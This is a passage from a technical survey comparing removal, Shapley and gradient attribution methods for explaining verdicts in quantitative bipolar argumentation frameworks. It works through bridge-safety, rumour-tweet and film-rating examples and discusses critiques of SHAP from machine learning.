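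That second order starts from a dispute that may never have existed, because people usually question an inspector's qualifications after hearing what the inspector found. The problem is clearer for a pure rebuttal. In the DF-QuAD version of the photographs example, the rebuttal raises the claim by 0.225. In half of the orders it comes before the report, has nothing to rebut and contributes 0. Its Shapley attribution is therefore +0.1125, half of its effect in the actual debate, and the report gets −0.1375.

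One remedy would be to average only over orders in which each argument is added after the one it answers. In the photographs example, this leaves one order and gives −0.25 for the report and +0.225 for the rebuttal. For any single chain, this method gives the same result as intrinsic removal.

With this restriction, the method is no longer symmetric. In the earlier case where the crack report has a base score of 0, the report and the log together lower the safety claim by 0.25, but neither lowers it alone. Ordinary Shapley attribution gives each −0.125. The restricted version always adds the report first, so the report gets 0 and the log gets −0.25. Equal shares seem fairer when an effect needs both arguments, but computing them requires considering a case where the log entry supports a report nobody has made.

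### Criticism from machine learning

Most criticism of Shapley-based explanations concerns machine learning, where the players are a model's input features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. Since a model usually cannot run with a feature missing, SHAP, the best-known tool, defines the value of a coalition as the model's average output when the coalition's features keep their actual values and the others vary.

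This can produce strange scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, yet its SHAP score is 0, while the second feature's score is 0.25. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with the first feature fixed, 1.25 with the second fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The first feature's marginal contribution is therefore +0.25 when it is fixed first and −0.25 when it is fixed second, and the two cancel.

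Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and propose a value function that gives a coalition 1 if its features guarantee an output close to the actual one and 0 otherwise. The first feature then gets 1 and the second 0. They also tested a simpler change, which measures only how often the output stays close to the actual one. On 112 inputs to six small decision trees, the ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified tool never did. However, the simpler change has no general guarantee, and the stricter value function is NP-hard to compute even for some models whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) repeat the criticism in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, using a three-feature model in which the decisive feature gets 0 and an irrelevant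 one gets −0.5.

Another reply is that a feature's relevance and its attribution are separate measures that need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that earlier work justified these scores on the grounds that a score of 0 means no influence. This is a fair objection to how people interpret the scores, but it does not show that the average itself is wrong.

The cancellation does carry over to argument graphs. Suppose the safety claim has a base score of 0.8, the crack report (0.55) attacks it and a load test (0.4) supports it. A fourth argument, "the engineers were well qualified" (0.5), supports both the report and the load test. Under DF-QuAD, the argument about the engineers lowers the claim by 0.18 when only the report is present, and raises it by 0.06 when only the load test is present or when both are. On its own it has no effect. With three players, the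 weights for these cases are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so its Shapley attribution is

(−0.18 + 0.06)/6 + 0.06/3 + 0/3 = 0.

Deleting the argument would nevertheless lower the claim's score from 0.74 to 0.68. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same cancelling effect for features, and adds that averaging over all possible subsets has no strong justification. The objection is at least as serious for a debate, where many subsets would make no sense as conversations.

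The difficulty of representing a missing feature only partly carries over to arguments. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that replacing missing features with zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Deleting an argument is simpler, since the semantics can still score the remaining graph. But we could also make an argument absent by keeping it in the graph and setting its base score to 0. In the bridge example, the log alone would then lower the safety claim by 0.25, through a crack report with a base score of 0. Both arguments would get −0.1875, whereas deletion gives −0.3125 for the report and −0.0625 for the log. Both versions satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes more generally that the axioms describe a game,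 and that we can interpret them only together with the translation that produced the game.

One prominent criticism of Shapley values mostly doesn't apply to DF-QuAD or QE. Varying features independently can create unrealistic inputs, such as a young child with a mortgage, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports that methods which do this overemphasise the algebra of the model and neglect the statistical patterns in the data. For DF-QuAD or QE, the algebra is what we want to explain. We know the whole rule, and it gives a definite score to every subset of arguments, even one that would make an odd debate. The criticism does apply if someone uses the attribution to explain the verdict of a human judge, who never applied the rule.

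### Cost and sampling

An exact calculation scores the topic once for every subset of the other arguments, which takes up to 2ⁿ forward passes. At 100,000 passes a second, twenty arguments would take about ten seconds, thirty about three hours and forty about four months. We can discard any argument with no path to the topic, because its Shapley value is 0. We can also reduce n by treating several arguments as one player, as Naudot and colleagues do. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no shortcut is likely to work for every game.

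The usual alternative is to sample m random orders. For each order, we add the arguments one at a time and record how much each one changes the topic's strength. We then average the changes for each argument. One order takes n forward passes and provides one observation for every argument. The estimates are correct on average, and they always add up to the topic's actual change because the changes within each order add up to it.

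In the bridge example, suppose the report comes first in six of ten random orders and the log comes first in the other four. The estimate for the report is (6 × −0.25 + 4 × −0.375)/10 = −0.30, and the estimate for the log is 6 × −0.125/10 = −0.075. The exact values are −0.3125 and −0.0625.

Early work on the accuracy of such estimates gave confidence intervals that hold only as the number of samples grows to infinity, as *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) recounts. Later work supplied bounds for any number of samples. If an argument's recorded changes always lie in an interval of width R, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its estimate is wrong by ε or more. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) uses it in this form:

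probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε² / R²).

For the crack report, R is 0.125, the distance between −0.25 and −0.375. With ten orders, the upper bound on the probability of an error of 0.05 or more is about 8 per cent, while the actual probability is about 2 per cent.

To cover all n arguments at once, we multiply the right-hand side by n. Solving for m shows how many orders guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε:

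m ≥ R² · ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

A single argument can change the topic's strength by at most 1 in either direction, so R is never more than 2. In this worst case, keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95 per cent probability for twenty arguments requires 5,348 orders, or about 107,000 forward passes, roughly a tenth of the number needed for the exact calculation. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 25 times as many orders and about 2.7 million passes, more than twice as many as the exact calculation. Sampling is more useful in larger disputes. With forty arguments and an error of 0.05, it takes about 236,000 passes, while the exact calculation takes about 1.1 trillion.

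A smaller R greatly reduces the number of orders needed. If no argument can ever change the topic by more than 0.25 in either direction, R is 0.5, and 335 orders are enough for the twenty arguments. Some papers use far fewer. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which applies the method to images, uses at most ten orders per image region but acknowledges that a small fixed number will not suffice for every game.

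An auditor may care more about which argument ranks first than about the exact numbers. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on choosing which passages to give a language model, derives the number of samples needed to keep the top of a ranking intact. That number depends on the gap between the last item kept and the first one dropped. If the two leading arguments in a dispute have attributions of −0.20 and −0.18, errors below 0.01 guarantee the right order, but for twenty arguments the exact calculation would take less computation than sampling enough orders for the worst-case guarantee. If the attributions are −0.30 and −0.10, errors below 0.1 are enough, and the worst-case number of sampled orders falls to 1,337.

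## Measuring sensitivity to an argument's base score

Removal and Shapley attribution both score the dispute with some arguments missing. Gradient attribution leaves every argument in place, changes one base score slightly and measures how fast the verdict responds. If σ_ε(a) is the topic's final strength after we raise τ(x) by a small amount ε, the gradient attribution of x is

the limit of [σ_ε(a) − σ(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0.

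This is the partial derivative of σ(a) with respect to τ(x). Čyras and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as one of their candidate measures. It resembles methods that explain a machine-learning model by its sensitivity to each input.

### The bridge verdict as a formula

Under DF-QuAD, the ultrasound log c is the crack report's only supporter, so σ(b) = 1 − (1 − τ(b)) · (1 − τ(c)). The report is the only attacker of the safety claim, so σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − σ(b)). Substituting the first formula into the second gives

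σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)) · (1 − τ(c)) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

If we raise the report's base score from 0.5 to 0.51, the claim falls to 0.1225. The fall of 0.0025 is a quarter of the increase. Differentiating gives the same rate for both arguments:

gradient attribution of b = −τ(a) · (1 − τ(c)) = −0.25

gradient attribution of c = −τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)) = −0.25.

Deletion gave −0.375 for the report and −0.125 for the log, so the report's effect was three times as large. The gradients are equal because the formula is symmetric in the two base scores. The formula would be the same if the log attacked the safety claim directly. Deleting the report also disconnects the log from the claim, whereas slightly changing a base score leaves every path intact.

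The tie depends on the base scores and on the semantics. If the report had a base score of 0.7, its attribution would stay at −0.25, but the log's would shrink to −0.15, because the log could strengthen the report less. Under QE with the original base scores, the report's attribution is about −0.259 and the log's is about −0.104.

Unlike the other methods, the gradient can also measure the topic's effect on itself. Kampik and colleagues give a gradient of 0.25 for a in this graph, so the verdict is as sensitive to the safety claim's own base score as to the base score of either other argument.

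### Carrying the derivative back through the graph

Writing out the whole formula would be tedious for a dispute with twenty arguments. The chain rule from calculus makes this unnecessary. We start at the topic and work backwards, computing for each argument x a number g(x), the rate at which the topic's strength changes with x's final strength. For the topic itself, g(a) = 1. For any other argument,

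g(x) = Σ g(y) · s(x, y), summed over all arguments y that x attacks or supports,

where s(x, y) is the rate at which y's final strength changes with x's. Under DF-QuAD, these rates are

s(x, y) = −m(y) · ∏ (1 − σ(z)) over the other attackers z of y, if x attacks y

s(x, y) = m(y) · ∏ (1 − σ(z)) over the other supporters z of y, if x supports y.

Here m(y) is τ(y) if y's attackers outweigh its supporters, and 1 − τ(y) if the supporters outweigh the attackers. The last step converts a rate for x's final strength into a rate for its base score:

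gradient attribution of x = g(x) · (1 − |α(x)|).

The factor 1 − |α(x)| is small when other arguments have moved x's strength most of the way to 0 or 1, because x's base score then has little effect on its final strength.

In the bridge example, the arrow from b to a has the rate −0.5, so g(b) = −0.5. The log, c, moves b half of the way to 1, which halves the effect of b's base score, so b's attribution is −0.25. The arrow from c to b has the rate 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so g(c) = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Nothing points at c, so its attribution equals g(c), which is −0.25.

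If an argument reaches the topic by several paths, the formula for g(x) adds their contributions. In the earlier dispute, "the inspector was not qualified" (0.5) attacks both the crack report (0.9) and the safety claim (0.5). Its direct attack on the claim contributes −0.275, and its attack on the report contributes +0.225 because a weaker report helps the claim. The attribution is therefore −0.05. Raising the argument's base score slightly would lower the claim's strength, although deleting the argument would lower it too.

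One backward pass uses each arrow once and gives the attribution of every argument. Neural networks learn by the same procedure, backpropagation. For twenty arguments, we need one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing each argument in turn takes twenty extra forward passes and computing exact Shapley values takes up to about a million. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of derivative, but with respect to weights on the arrows.

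### What the numbers guarantee under DF-QuAD

*Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2023) is the main theoretical study of the method. It shows that the arrows alone determine the sign when an argument has only one path to the topic. The attribution is negative or 0 if the path contains an odd number of attacks, as for a direct attacker, and positive or 0 if it contains an even number or none, as for a direct supporter. The ultrasound log supports an attacker, so its path contains one attack and its attribution is negative. An argument with no path to the topic always gets 0. If an argument has several paths, as the inspector's does, the sign depends on the base scores.

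Yin and colleagues also state that, for an argument with a single path, the gradient stays constant as the argument's own base score varies. Multiplying the gradient by the base score would then give the argument's exact effect compared with a base score of 0. For the crack report, the product is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, and reducing the report's base score to 0 does raise the safety claim by 0.125, to 0.25.

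However, the result needs another condition. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.8, an attacker of strength 0.6 and a supporter of strength 0.4. Its final strength is 0.64, and the attacker's gradient is −0.8. Reducing the attacker's base score to 0 should therefore raise the claim by 0.48, to an impossible 1.12. The claim actually rises by only 0.24, to 0.88, because the rate of 0.8 applies only until the attacker's strength falls to 0.4. Below that, the supporter is stronger than the attacker and the rate drops to 0.2. The result holds if the change never reverses whether attackers or supporters are stronger anywhere along the path, or if every argument where this reversal happens has a base score of 0.5. Two further results, which use the gradient to compare the effects of different arguments, need the same condition. Even without it, the gradient gives the correct direction of change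 whenever it is not 0.

When several paths connect an argument to the topic, the gradient can vary even if the stronger side, attack or support, stays the same at every argument. In one counterexample from Yin and colleagues, an argument supports two others, both of which support the topic, and all four have a base score of 0.5. If the first argument's base score is changed to t, the topic's strength is 1 − 0.125 · (1 − t)². At t = 0.5 the gradient is 0.125, which predicts a fall of 0.0625 if t drops to 0. The actual fall is 0.09375, because each path has more effect when the other is weaker. Yin and colleagues regard such failures as "a feature, not a bug", since a faithful explanation has to reflect how the semantics behaves.

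### Two case studies

The first case study concerns a tweet reporting that up to 20 people were being held hostage in a café in Sydney. An earlier system had arranged seven replies into an argument graph to judge whether the tweet was a rumour. With all base scores at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the tweet a strength of 0.594, so the tweet counts as true because its strength is above 0.5.

| Reply | Role in the graph | Gradient attribution |
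|---|---|---|
| "yeah terrible" | supports the tweet | +0.3750 |
| "pretty sure it was" | supports the tweet | +0.1250 |
| "this number is ridiculous" | attacks "all reports say 13" | +0.0625 |
| "not convincing at all" | attacks "this number is ridiculous" | −0.0625 |
| "you are an insensitive idiot!" | attacks "this number is ridiculous" | −0.0625 |
| "nonsense" | attacks "pretty sure it was" | −0.1250 |
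| "all reports say 13" | attacks the tweet | −0.4375 |

The ranking shows which base scores the computed verdict is most sensitive to, which would not be obvious from the graph alone. It also reveals a weakness in the graph. Because every reply has the same base score, a reply that offers no evidence has the largest positive attribution, and the insult counts exactly as much as the criticism beside it.

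The attributions add up to −0.125, although the tweet's strength rose by 0.094. Gradients are rates of change, so they need not add up to the total change.

The second case study uses the Rotten Tomatoes film graph. The writing argument attacks the film and has the largest gradient in absolute terms, −0.21, compared with 0.176 for acting. But its base score is only 0.02, so reducing that score to 0 would raise the film's score by 0.004, a much smaller effect than acting has.

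### A base score of 0 is not deletion

Yin and colleagues describe some of their results in terms of removing an argument, but their formal definitions set its base score to 0. The two operations can give different verdicts. In the bridge example, the safety claim's final score is 0.25 if we set the crack report's base score to 0, because the log still strengthens the report, but 0.5 if we delete the report.

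Setting the base score to 0 means that someone has made the claim about the crack, and that it has no credibility of its own but can still gain some from evidence, whereas deleting the argument means that nobody has made the claim. An auditor who discovers that the inspector's signature was forged may want the comparison that sets the base score to 0, because the log could still show a crack. An auditor who wants to strike the report from the record needs the comparison that deletes the argument.

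Under DF-QuAD and QE, reducing an argument's base score to 0 has a different effect from deleting the argument only if its supporters outweigh its attackers. Otherwise its final strength is also 0, and it affects nothing. None of the seven replies to the tweet has a supporter, so the two operations have the same effect on the result for each reply. In the film graph, where acting has two supporters, reducing acting's base score to 0 lowers the film's score by 0.028, while deleting acting lowers it by 0.051.

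The gap is far larger in a graph of 48 arguments about a suspected e-commerce fraud, which Yin and colleagues analyse in an appendix. DF-QuAD gives a strength of 0.254 to the topic, that investigators should open a case. The argument "The fraud elements are satisfied" has a gradient of about 0.00000001. Its supporting arguments have already raised its strength almost to 1, so reducing its own base score to 0 would leave the verdict practically unchanged. Deleting the argument, however, would lower the verdict to about 0.004, because it is the only support for the claim that fraud occurred.

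### Where the gradient misleads

Redundant arguments cause the same problem here as they do for removal. For both the snapped cable and the collapsed pier, the gradient under DF-QuAD is −0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, because the other objection already has strength 1. Kampik and colleagues point out that every attribution can therefore be 0 even though the topic's strength has changed. Under QE, each objection gets −0.08, and the two together account for less than half of the claim's fall of 0.4.

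QE's gradients can also mislead when attack and support are equal. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker and one supporter, both of strength 0.5. The energy is 0, where the curve h is flat, so both gradients are 0. Yet deleting the attacker would raise the claim to 0.6, and deleting the supporter would lower it to 0.4. An auditor who relied on the gradients would conclude that neither argument mattered, when in fact each was offsetting the other.

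The gradient can also be nonzero for an argument that has no effect. Suppose the only objection to the safety claim is "an anonymous caller saw the deck sag", with a base score of 0. The objection has no effect, so the claim stays at 0.5. But its gradient under DF-QuAD is −0.5, because the claim's score would fall if the objection's base score rose above 0. Kampik and colleagues use similar graphs under other semantics to show that gradient attribution fails counterfactuality.

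All of these problems arise because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the current base scores. It may poorly predict the effect of a change from 0.5 to 0.9, and in some graphs raising a base score first lowers the verdict and then raises it.

Sometimes there is no single gradient, even for small changes. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.8, and its attacker and supporter both have strength 0.4. Under DF-QuAD, raising the attacker's strength by 0.05 lowers the claim's strength by 0.04, but reducing it by 0.05 raises the claim's strength by only 0.01. The rate is −0.8 in one direction and −0.2 in the other. Both Yin and colleagues and Kampik and colleagues treat DF-QuAD as differentiable everywhere, which overlooks such ties. The 2023 formula gives the rate for an increase, which is −0.8 for the attacker and +0.2 for the supporter. A tool could report both rates. The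 two rates are equal if the claim's base score is 0.5, and QE avoids the problem because its curve is smooth. Rules that count only the strongest attacker can have the same problem when two attackers tie for strongest.

### Which base score to check first

Base scores are often rough estimates, and the gradient shows which one would affect the verdict most if it were slightly wrong. In their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Yin and colleagues recommend the gradient when the concern is robustness to small changes. They also use it to look for racial bias in a small neural network, partly because it takes less computation than Shapley values.

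Suppose the log in the bridge example should have had a base score of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Based on the gradient under DF-QuAD, the verdict should change by −0.25 × 0.05 = −0.0125. Recomputing the verdict gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.1125, which is exactly 0.0125 lower. The same error in the report's base score would have the same effect, so under DF-QuAD there is no reason to check one score before the other. Under QE, an error of 0.05 lowers the verdict by about 0.013 if it is in the report's score and by about 0.005 if it is in the log's, so the report's score should be checked first.

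When several scores are wrong at once, adding the predicted changes approximates the total change well if the errors are small. If the report and the log should both have had base scores of 0.55, the gradients predict a verdict of 0.1 under DF-QuAD, and the actual verdict is 0.10125.

The film graph shows why a nearly irrelevant argument may still need checking. The writing argument, with a base score of 0.02, lowered the film's score by only 0.004. If its base score should have been 0.07, the film's score would fall by a further 0.0105, about two and a half times the original effect. Removal attribution would rank writing last, but an auditor who doubts the base scores has good reason to check it early.

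Some base scores are also more reliable than others. Suppose the log comes from a calibrated instrument and its score could be off by 0.02, while the report's could be off by 0.10. The gradients are equal, but the likely effects on the DF-QuAD verdict are 0.005 for the log and 0.025 for the report, so the auditor should check the report first. Finding the base-score changes that would produce a particular outcome requires a search. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to reverse the ranking of two claims.

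## Why the methods disagree and which principles each satisfies

The bridge dispute has only two arguments besides the safety claim, yet four attribution methods and two semantics give each of them eight attributions.

| Method | Report, DF-QuAD | Log, DF-QuAD | Sum, DF-QuAD | Report, QE | Log, QE | Sum, QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.132 | −0.032 | −0.165 |
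| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.1 | −0.032 | −0.132 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 | −0.116 | −0.016 | −0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.260 | −0.104 | −0.363 |

The claim's strength fell by 0.375 under DF-QuAD and by 0.132 under QE. In all eight pairs, both arguments count against the claim and the crack report counts at least as much as the ultrasound log, but the amounts differ.

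As before, removal, intrinsic removal and Shapley attribution differ only in how they credit the log's support for the report. Removal credits it in full to both arguments, intrinsic removal credits it to the log alone, and Shapley attribution credits half to each.

The semantics determines the size of the effects. Under DF-QuAD, the report alone lowers the claim by 0.25 and the log's support adds 0.125. Under QE, these effects are 0.1 and about 0.032. Changing the semantics changes almost every number in the table, but not the rule for crediting the log's support. The gradient measures slopes at the current base scores instead of using these effects. Those slopes also depend on the semantics, and the report and the log tie only under DF-QuAD.

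Two tools that use the same semantics but different attribution methods can both be right, because the methods measure different things. Tools that use the same method with different semantics score the dispute itself differently, and no attribution method can settle which scoring is right.

### The principles

Principles make the differences between methods precise. Čyras and colleagues proposed contribution existence and directionality in 2022, and Kampik and colleagues added the others. For a topic a and another argument x, they require the following:

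- Contribution existence: if σ(a) differs from τ(a), at least one argument other than a has a nonzero attribution.
- Efficiency: the attributions of all arguments other than a add up to σ(a) − τ(a).
- Directionality: if no path of arrows leads from x to a, the attribution of x is 0.
- Counterfactuality: if the attribution of x is negative, a is weaker in the full graph than in the graph without x. If it is positive, a is stronger in the full graph, and if it is 0, deleting x makes no difference.
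- Local faithfulness: within some distance δ > 0 of x's current base score, a negative attribution means that any higher base score for x lowers σ(a) and any lower one raises it. A positive attribution means the reverse.
- Strong faithfulness: the same holds for every base score from 0 to 1, and an attribution of 0 means that no base score for x would change σ(a).

A method satisfies a principle under a semantics only if the condition holds for every topic in every graph without cycles. Efficiency implies contribution existence, since a nonzero sum must have at least one nonzero term. Local faithfulness places no condition on an attribution of 0, because x's effect may change direction exactly at x's current base score.

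Counterfactuality and local faithfulness also have strict versions that fix the attribution's size as well as its sign. Strict counterfactuality requires the attribution to equal the change in σ(a) that deleting x produces. Strict local faithfulness requires the product of the attribution and a small change in x's base score to approximate the resulting change in σ(a), with an error that shrinks faster than the change in the base score. Naudot and colleagues later added the condition that x is not the topic itself.

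### Which method satisfies which principle

Kampik and colleagues tested the methods under five semantics: DF-QuAD, QE, the Euler-based semantics (EB), and two hybrids, SD-DF-QuAD and EBT. SD-DF-QuAD combines arguments by multiplication, as DF-QuAD does, but passes the size v of the aggregate through the curve v/(1 + v). EBT has the same influence step as EB but counts only the strongest attacker and strongest supporter. Each cell below lists the semantics under which Kampik and colleagues report that the method satisfies the principle.

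| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | QE, EB | QE, EB | all five | QE, EB |
| Efficiency | none | none | all five | none |
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
| Counterfactuality | all five | none | none | none |
| Local faithfulness | none | none | none | all five |
| Strong faithfulness | none | none | none | none |

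Each of the three main methods is the only one to satisfy a particular principle under all five semantics: counterfactuality for removal, efficiency for Shapley attribution, and local faithfulness for the gradient. Intrinsic removal has no such principle. Kampik and colleagues say they could design one to fit it, but that this would arguably be pointless.

The snapped cable and the collapsed pier show why removal, intrinsic removal and the gradient can fail contribution existence. All three methods give both objections 0 under DF-QuAD, SD-DF-QuAD and EBT. QE and EB add strengths, so each objection still makes a difference. Shapley attribution satisfies the principle under all five semantics because it is efficient.

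The same two objections show that the other methods are not efficient under EB either. Together, the objections lower the claim by about 0.202, but their removal attributions, plain or intrinsic, add up to −0.138 and their gradients to −0.089.

All the methods satisfy directionality because all five semantics compute an argument's strength only from arguments that can reach it. The result therefore depends on the semantics as much as on the methods. Kampik and colleagues imagine a rule under which an argument loses strength for every argument it attacks. If b attacks a and both have a base score of 1, b falls to 0, and deleting a would restore it to 1. Under Removal, a's attribution for b's strength would then be −1, although no arrow leads from a to b.

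Removal satisfies counterfactuality by definition. The gradient fails because the effect of a small change can differ from that of deletion, and Shapley attribution fails because an argument may have the opposite effect in smaller versions of the dispute. Intrinsic removal fails because it leaves out the strength an argument gets from its supporters.

The gradient likewise satisfies local faithfulness by definition, provided that the gradient exists. At ties where DF-QuAD has two different rates of change, no single number can satisfy the strict version. Removal and Shapley attribution both compare an argument's presence with its absence, and the verdict may change direction between those two points, so their signs can differ from the gradient's. In one QE graph, an argument has a removal attribution of −0.011 but a gradient of +0.030.

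The table's entry for removal and contribution existence under QE needs a qualification. Kampik and colleagues prove that removal satisfies the principle, but their proof does not account for arguments whose final strength is 0. Suppose the topic has a base score of 0.5 and an attacker x of strength 0.6. The topic also has three other attackers, each with a base score of 0. Argument x attacks all three, and an argument z of strength 0.5 supports them. Since x is stronger than z, the three stay at 0, and x alone lowers the topic to 0.368.

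If we delete x, z raises each of the three attackers to 0.2. Together they attack with a strength of 0.6, the same as x did, so the topic stays at 0.368. Deleting any other argument changes nothing either. Every removal attribution is therefore 0, although the topic fell by 0.132. Shapley attribution assigns x −0.094 of that change. The result does hold if every base score is above 0. Naudot and colleagues also observe that, with influence curves of the type QE uses, deleting any single argument may have no effect.

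### Why no method can satisfy them all

We might hope for a better method that satisfies every principle. Kampik and colleagues constructed a graph that rules this out.

In a version of their graph about the bridge, argument e is "the new scanner is reliable". It supports three findings made with the scanner. One, that the deck is sound, supports the safety claim. The other two, a crack in a pier and rust in a cable, attack it. All three findings have a base score of 0 because each is only as credible as the scanner. The safety claim has a base score of 0.5.

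If we also write e for the scanner argument's base score, DF-QuAD gives each finding a strength of e. The aggregate at the claim is

(1 − e)² − (1 − e) = −e(1 − e),

so the claim's final strength is

σ(a) = 0.5 − 0.5 · e(1 − e) = 0.5 · (1 − e + e²).

As e rises from 0 to 0.5, the claim's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.375, because two objections outweigh one supporter. It then rises back to 0.5 at e = 1. A single supporter of strength 1 has the maximum effect under DF-QuAD, so the extra objection no longer has any effect.

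At e = 0.6 the claim's strength is 0.38. Without the scanner argument, all three findings would have strength 0 and the claim would stay at 0.5. The removal attribution is therefore −0.12, and counterfactuality requires any attribution of e to be negative. The gradient is

0.5 · (2e − 1) = +0.1,

so slightly raising e raises the claim, and local faithfulness forbids a negative attribution. No number can meet both requirements. Under DF-QuAD, then, no attribution method can satisfy both principles, whether or not anyone has invented it yet. Other graphs from Kampik and colleagues show the same conflict under the remaining four semantics.

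No attribution can satisfy strong faithfulness on the scanner graph either. At e = 0.2, the claim's strength is 0.42. Increasing e slightly would lower the strength, but increasing it to 0.9 would raise the strength to 0.455. A negative attribution would be wrong about the large increase in e, a positive one would be wrong about the small increase, and an attribution of 0 would be wrong about both.

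Efficiency conflicts with the other two principles in an even simpler case. Under DF-QuAD, deleting either the cable or the pier objection leaves the claim's score unchanged, so counterfactuality requires both attributions to be 0. Local faithfulness requires the same, because slightly lowering either objection's base score also has no effect. But the claim's score fell by 0.5, and efficiency requires the attributions to add up to −0.5, so any method that satisfies efficiency here must violate the other two principles.

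Whether the two methods conflict on a particular graph depends on the semantics. Under QE, each of the scanner's findings has strength h(e), and the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 · h(h(e)), which falls throughout as e rises from 0 to 1. At e = 0.6, the removal attribution is −0.033 and the gradient is −0.150, so the two methods agree on the sign. An auditor using the gradient would conclude that more trust in the scanner helps the claim under DF-QuAD but hurts it under QE.

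For attack-only graphs, Al Anaissy and colleagues extended balanced impact, the principle that separate impacts add up to the joint impact, from pairs of arguments to sets of any size. Their path-based Shapley measure satisfies the extended principle under all four semantics they tested, while their deletion-based measure satisfies it under none. Delobelle and Villata had stated that deletion satisfies balanced impact under the counting semantics, but Al Anaissy and colleagues found a counterexample in which two arguments have separate impacts of −0.327 and −0.034 but a joint impact of −0.327. The deletion method measures the joint impact after removing outside arguments' attacks on the pair, which also removes the more distant argument's only path to the topic.

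The path-based measure satisfies balanced impact by definition. Al Anaissy and colleagues acknowledge that balanced impact makes sets easier to explain but prevents a measure from representing arguments whose combined force differs from the sum of their separate forces. The path-based impacts in the photographs example also showed that balanced impact does not guarantee efficiency.

### The film rating

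The Rotten Tomatoes graph shows how much these differences matter in a realistic case. Acting and directing support the film, two actors' performances support acting, and writing attacks the film. Under DF-QuAD, Kampik and colleagues obtain these attributions:

| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | +0.0514 | +0.0447 | +0.1763 |
| First actor | +0.0078 | +0.0041 | +0.1559 |
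| Second actor | +0.0111 | +0.0058 | +0.1592 |
| Directing | +0.0078 | +0.0112 | +0.1558 |
| Writing | −0.0042 | −0.0081 | −0.2100 |

The methods agree on every sign and all give acting the largest positive attribution, but they rank the other arguments differently. Removal puts the second actor next, while Shapley attribution puts directing next and gives it almost twice as much as the second actor. In absolute size, writing comes last under removal, third under Shapley attribution and first under the gradient.

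The structure of the graph explains these differences. An actor's performance affects the film's score only if acting is already in the graph when the performance is added, which happens in half of the possible orders. The actors' Shapley attributions are therefore about half of their removal attributions. Directing has a higher attribution under Shapley than under removal because it is sometimes added before acting, when the film's score has more room to rise.

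Writing's Shapley attribution is nearly twice its removal attribution for a similar reason. The film has a base score of 0.79. When a supporter is already present, writing lowers the film's strength by 0.02 × 0.21 = 0.0042. In one order out of three, writing arrives before both acting and directing and lowers the film's strength by 0.02 × 0.79 = 0.0158. The average over all orders is −0.0081.

A studio that wanted to know which element was responsible for the film's score would look at the Shapley column, whose values add up to the actual rise of 0.058, while a critic who doubted the automated sentiment scores behind the graph would look at the gradients.

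### An impossibility theorem from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have their own negative result about attributions, and it covers SHAP, the best-known Shapley method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's attribution reveals how the model's output would respond to a change in that feature, such as whether a higher income would make a loan more likely. The paper considers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

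Suppose we want to tell models whose output rises with a feature near the current input from models whose output falls. A test's specificity is the share of rising models it classifies correctly in the worst case, and its sensitivity is the corresponding share of falling models. The theorem states that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, any test based only on complete and linear attributions satisfies

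specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

The proof uses the fact that these attributions also depend on the model's behaviour far from the current input. We can fix how the model behaves near the input, then adjust it elsewhere to give the feature any attribution we like. A model that rises near the input can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

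Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. In theory, the gradient also reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

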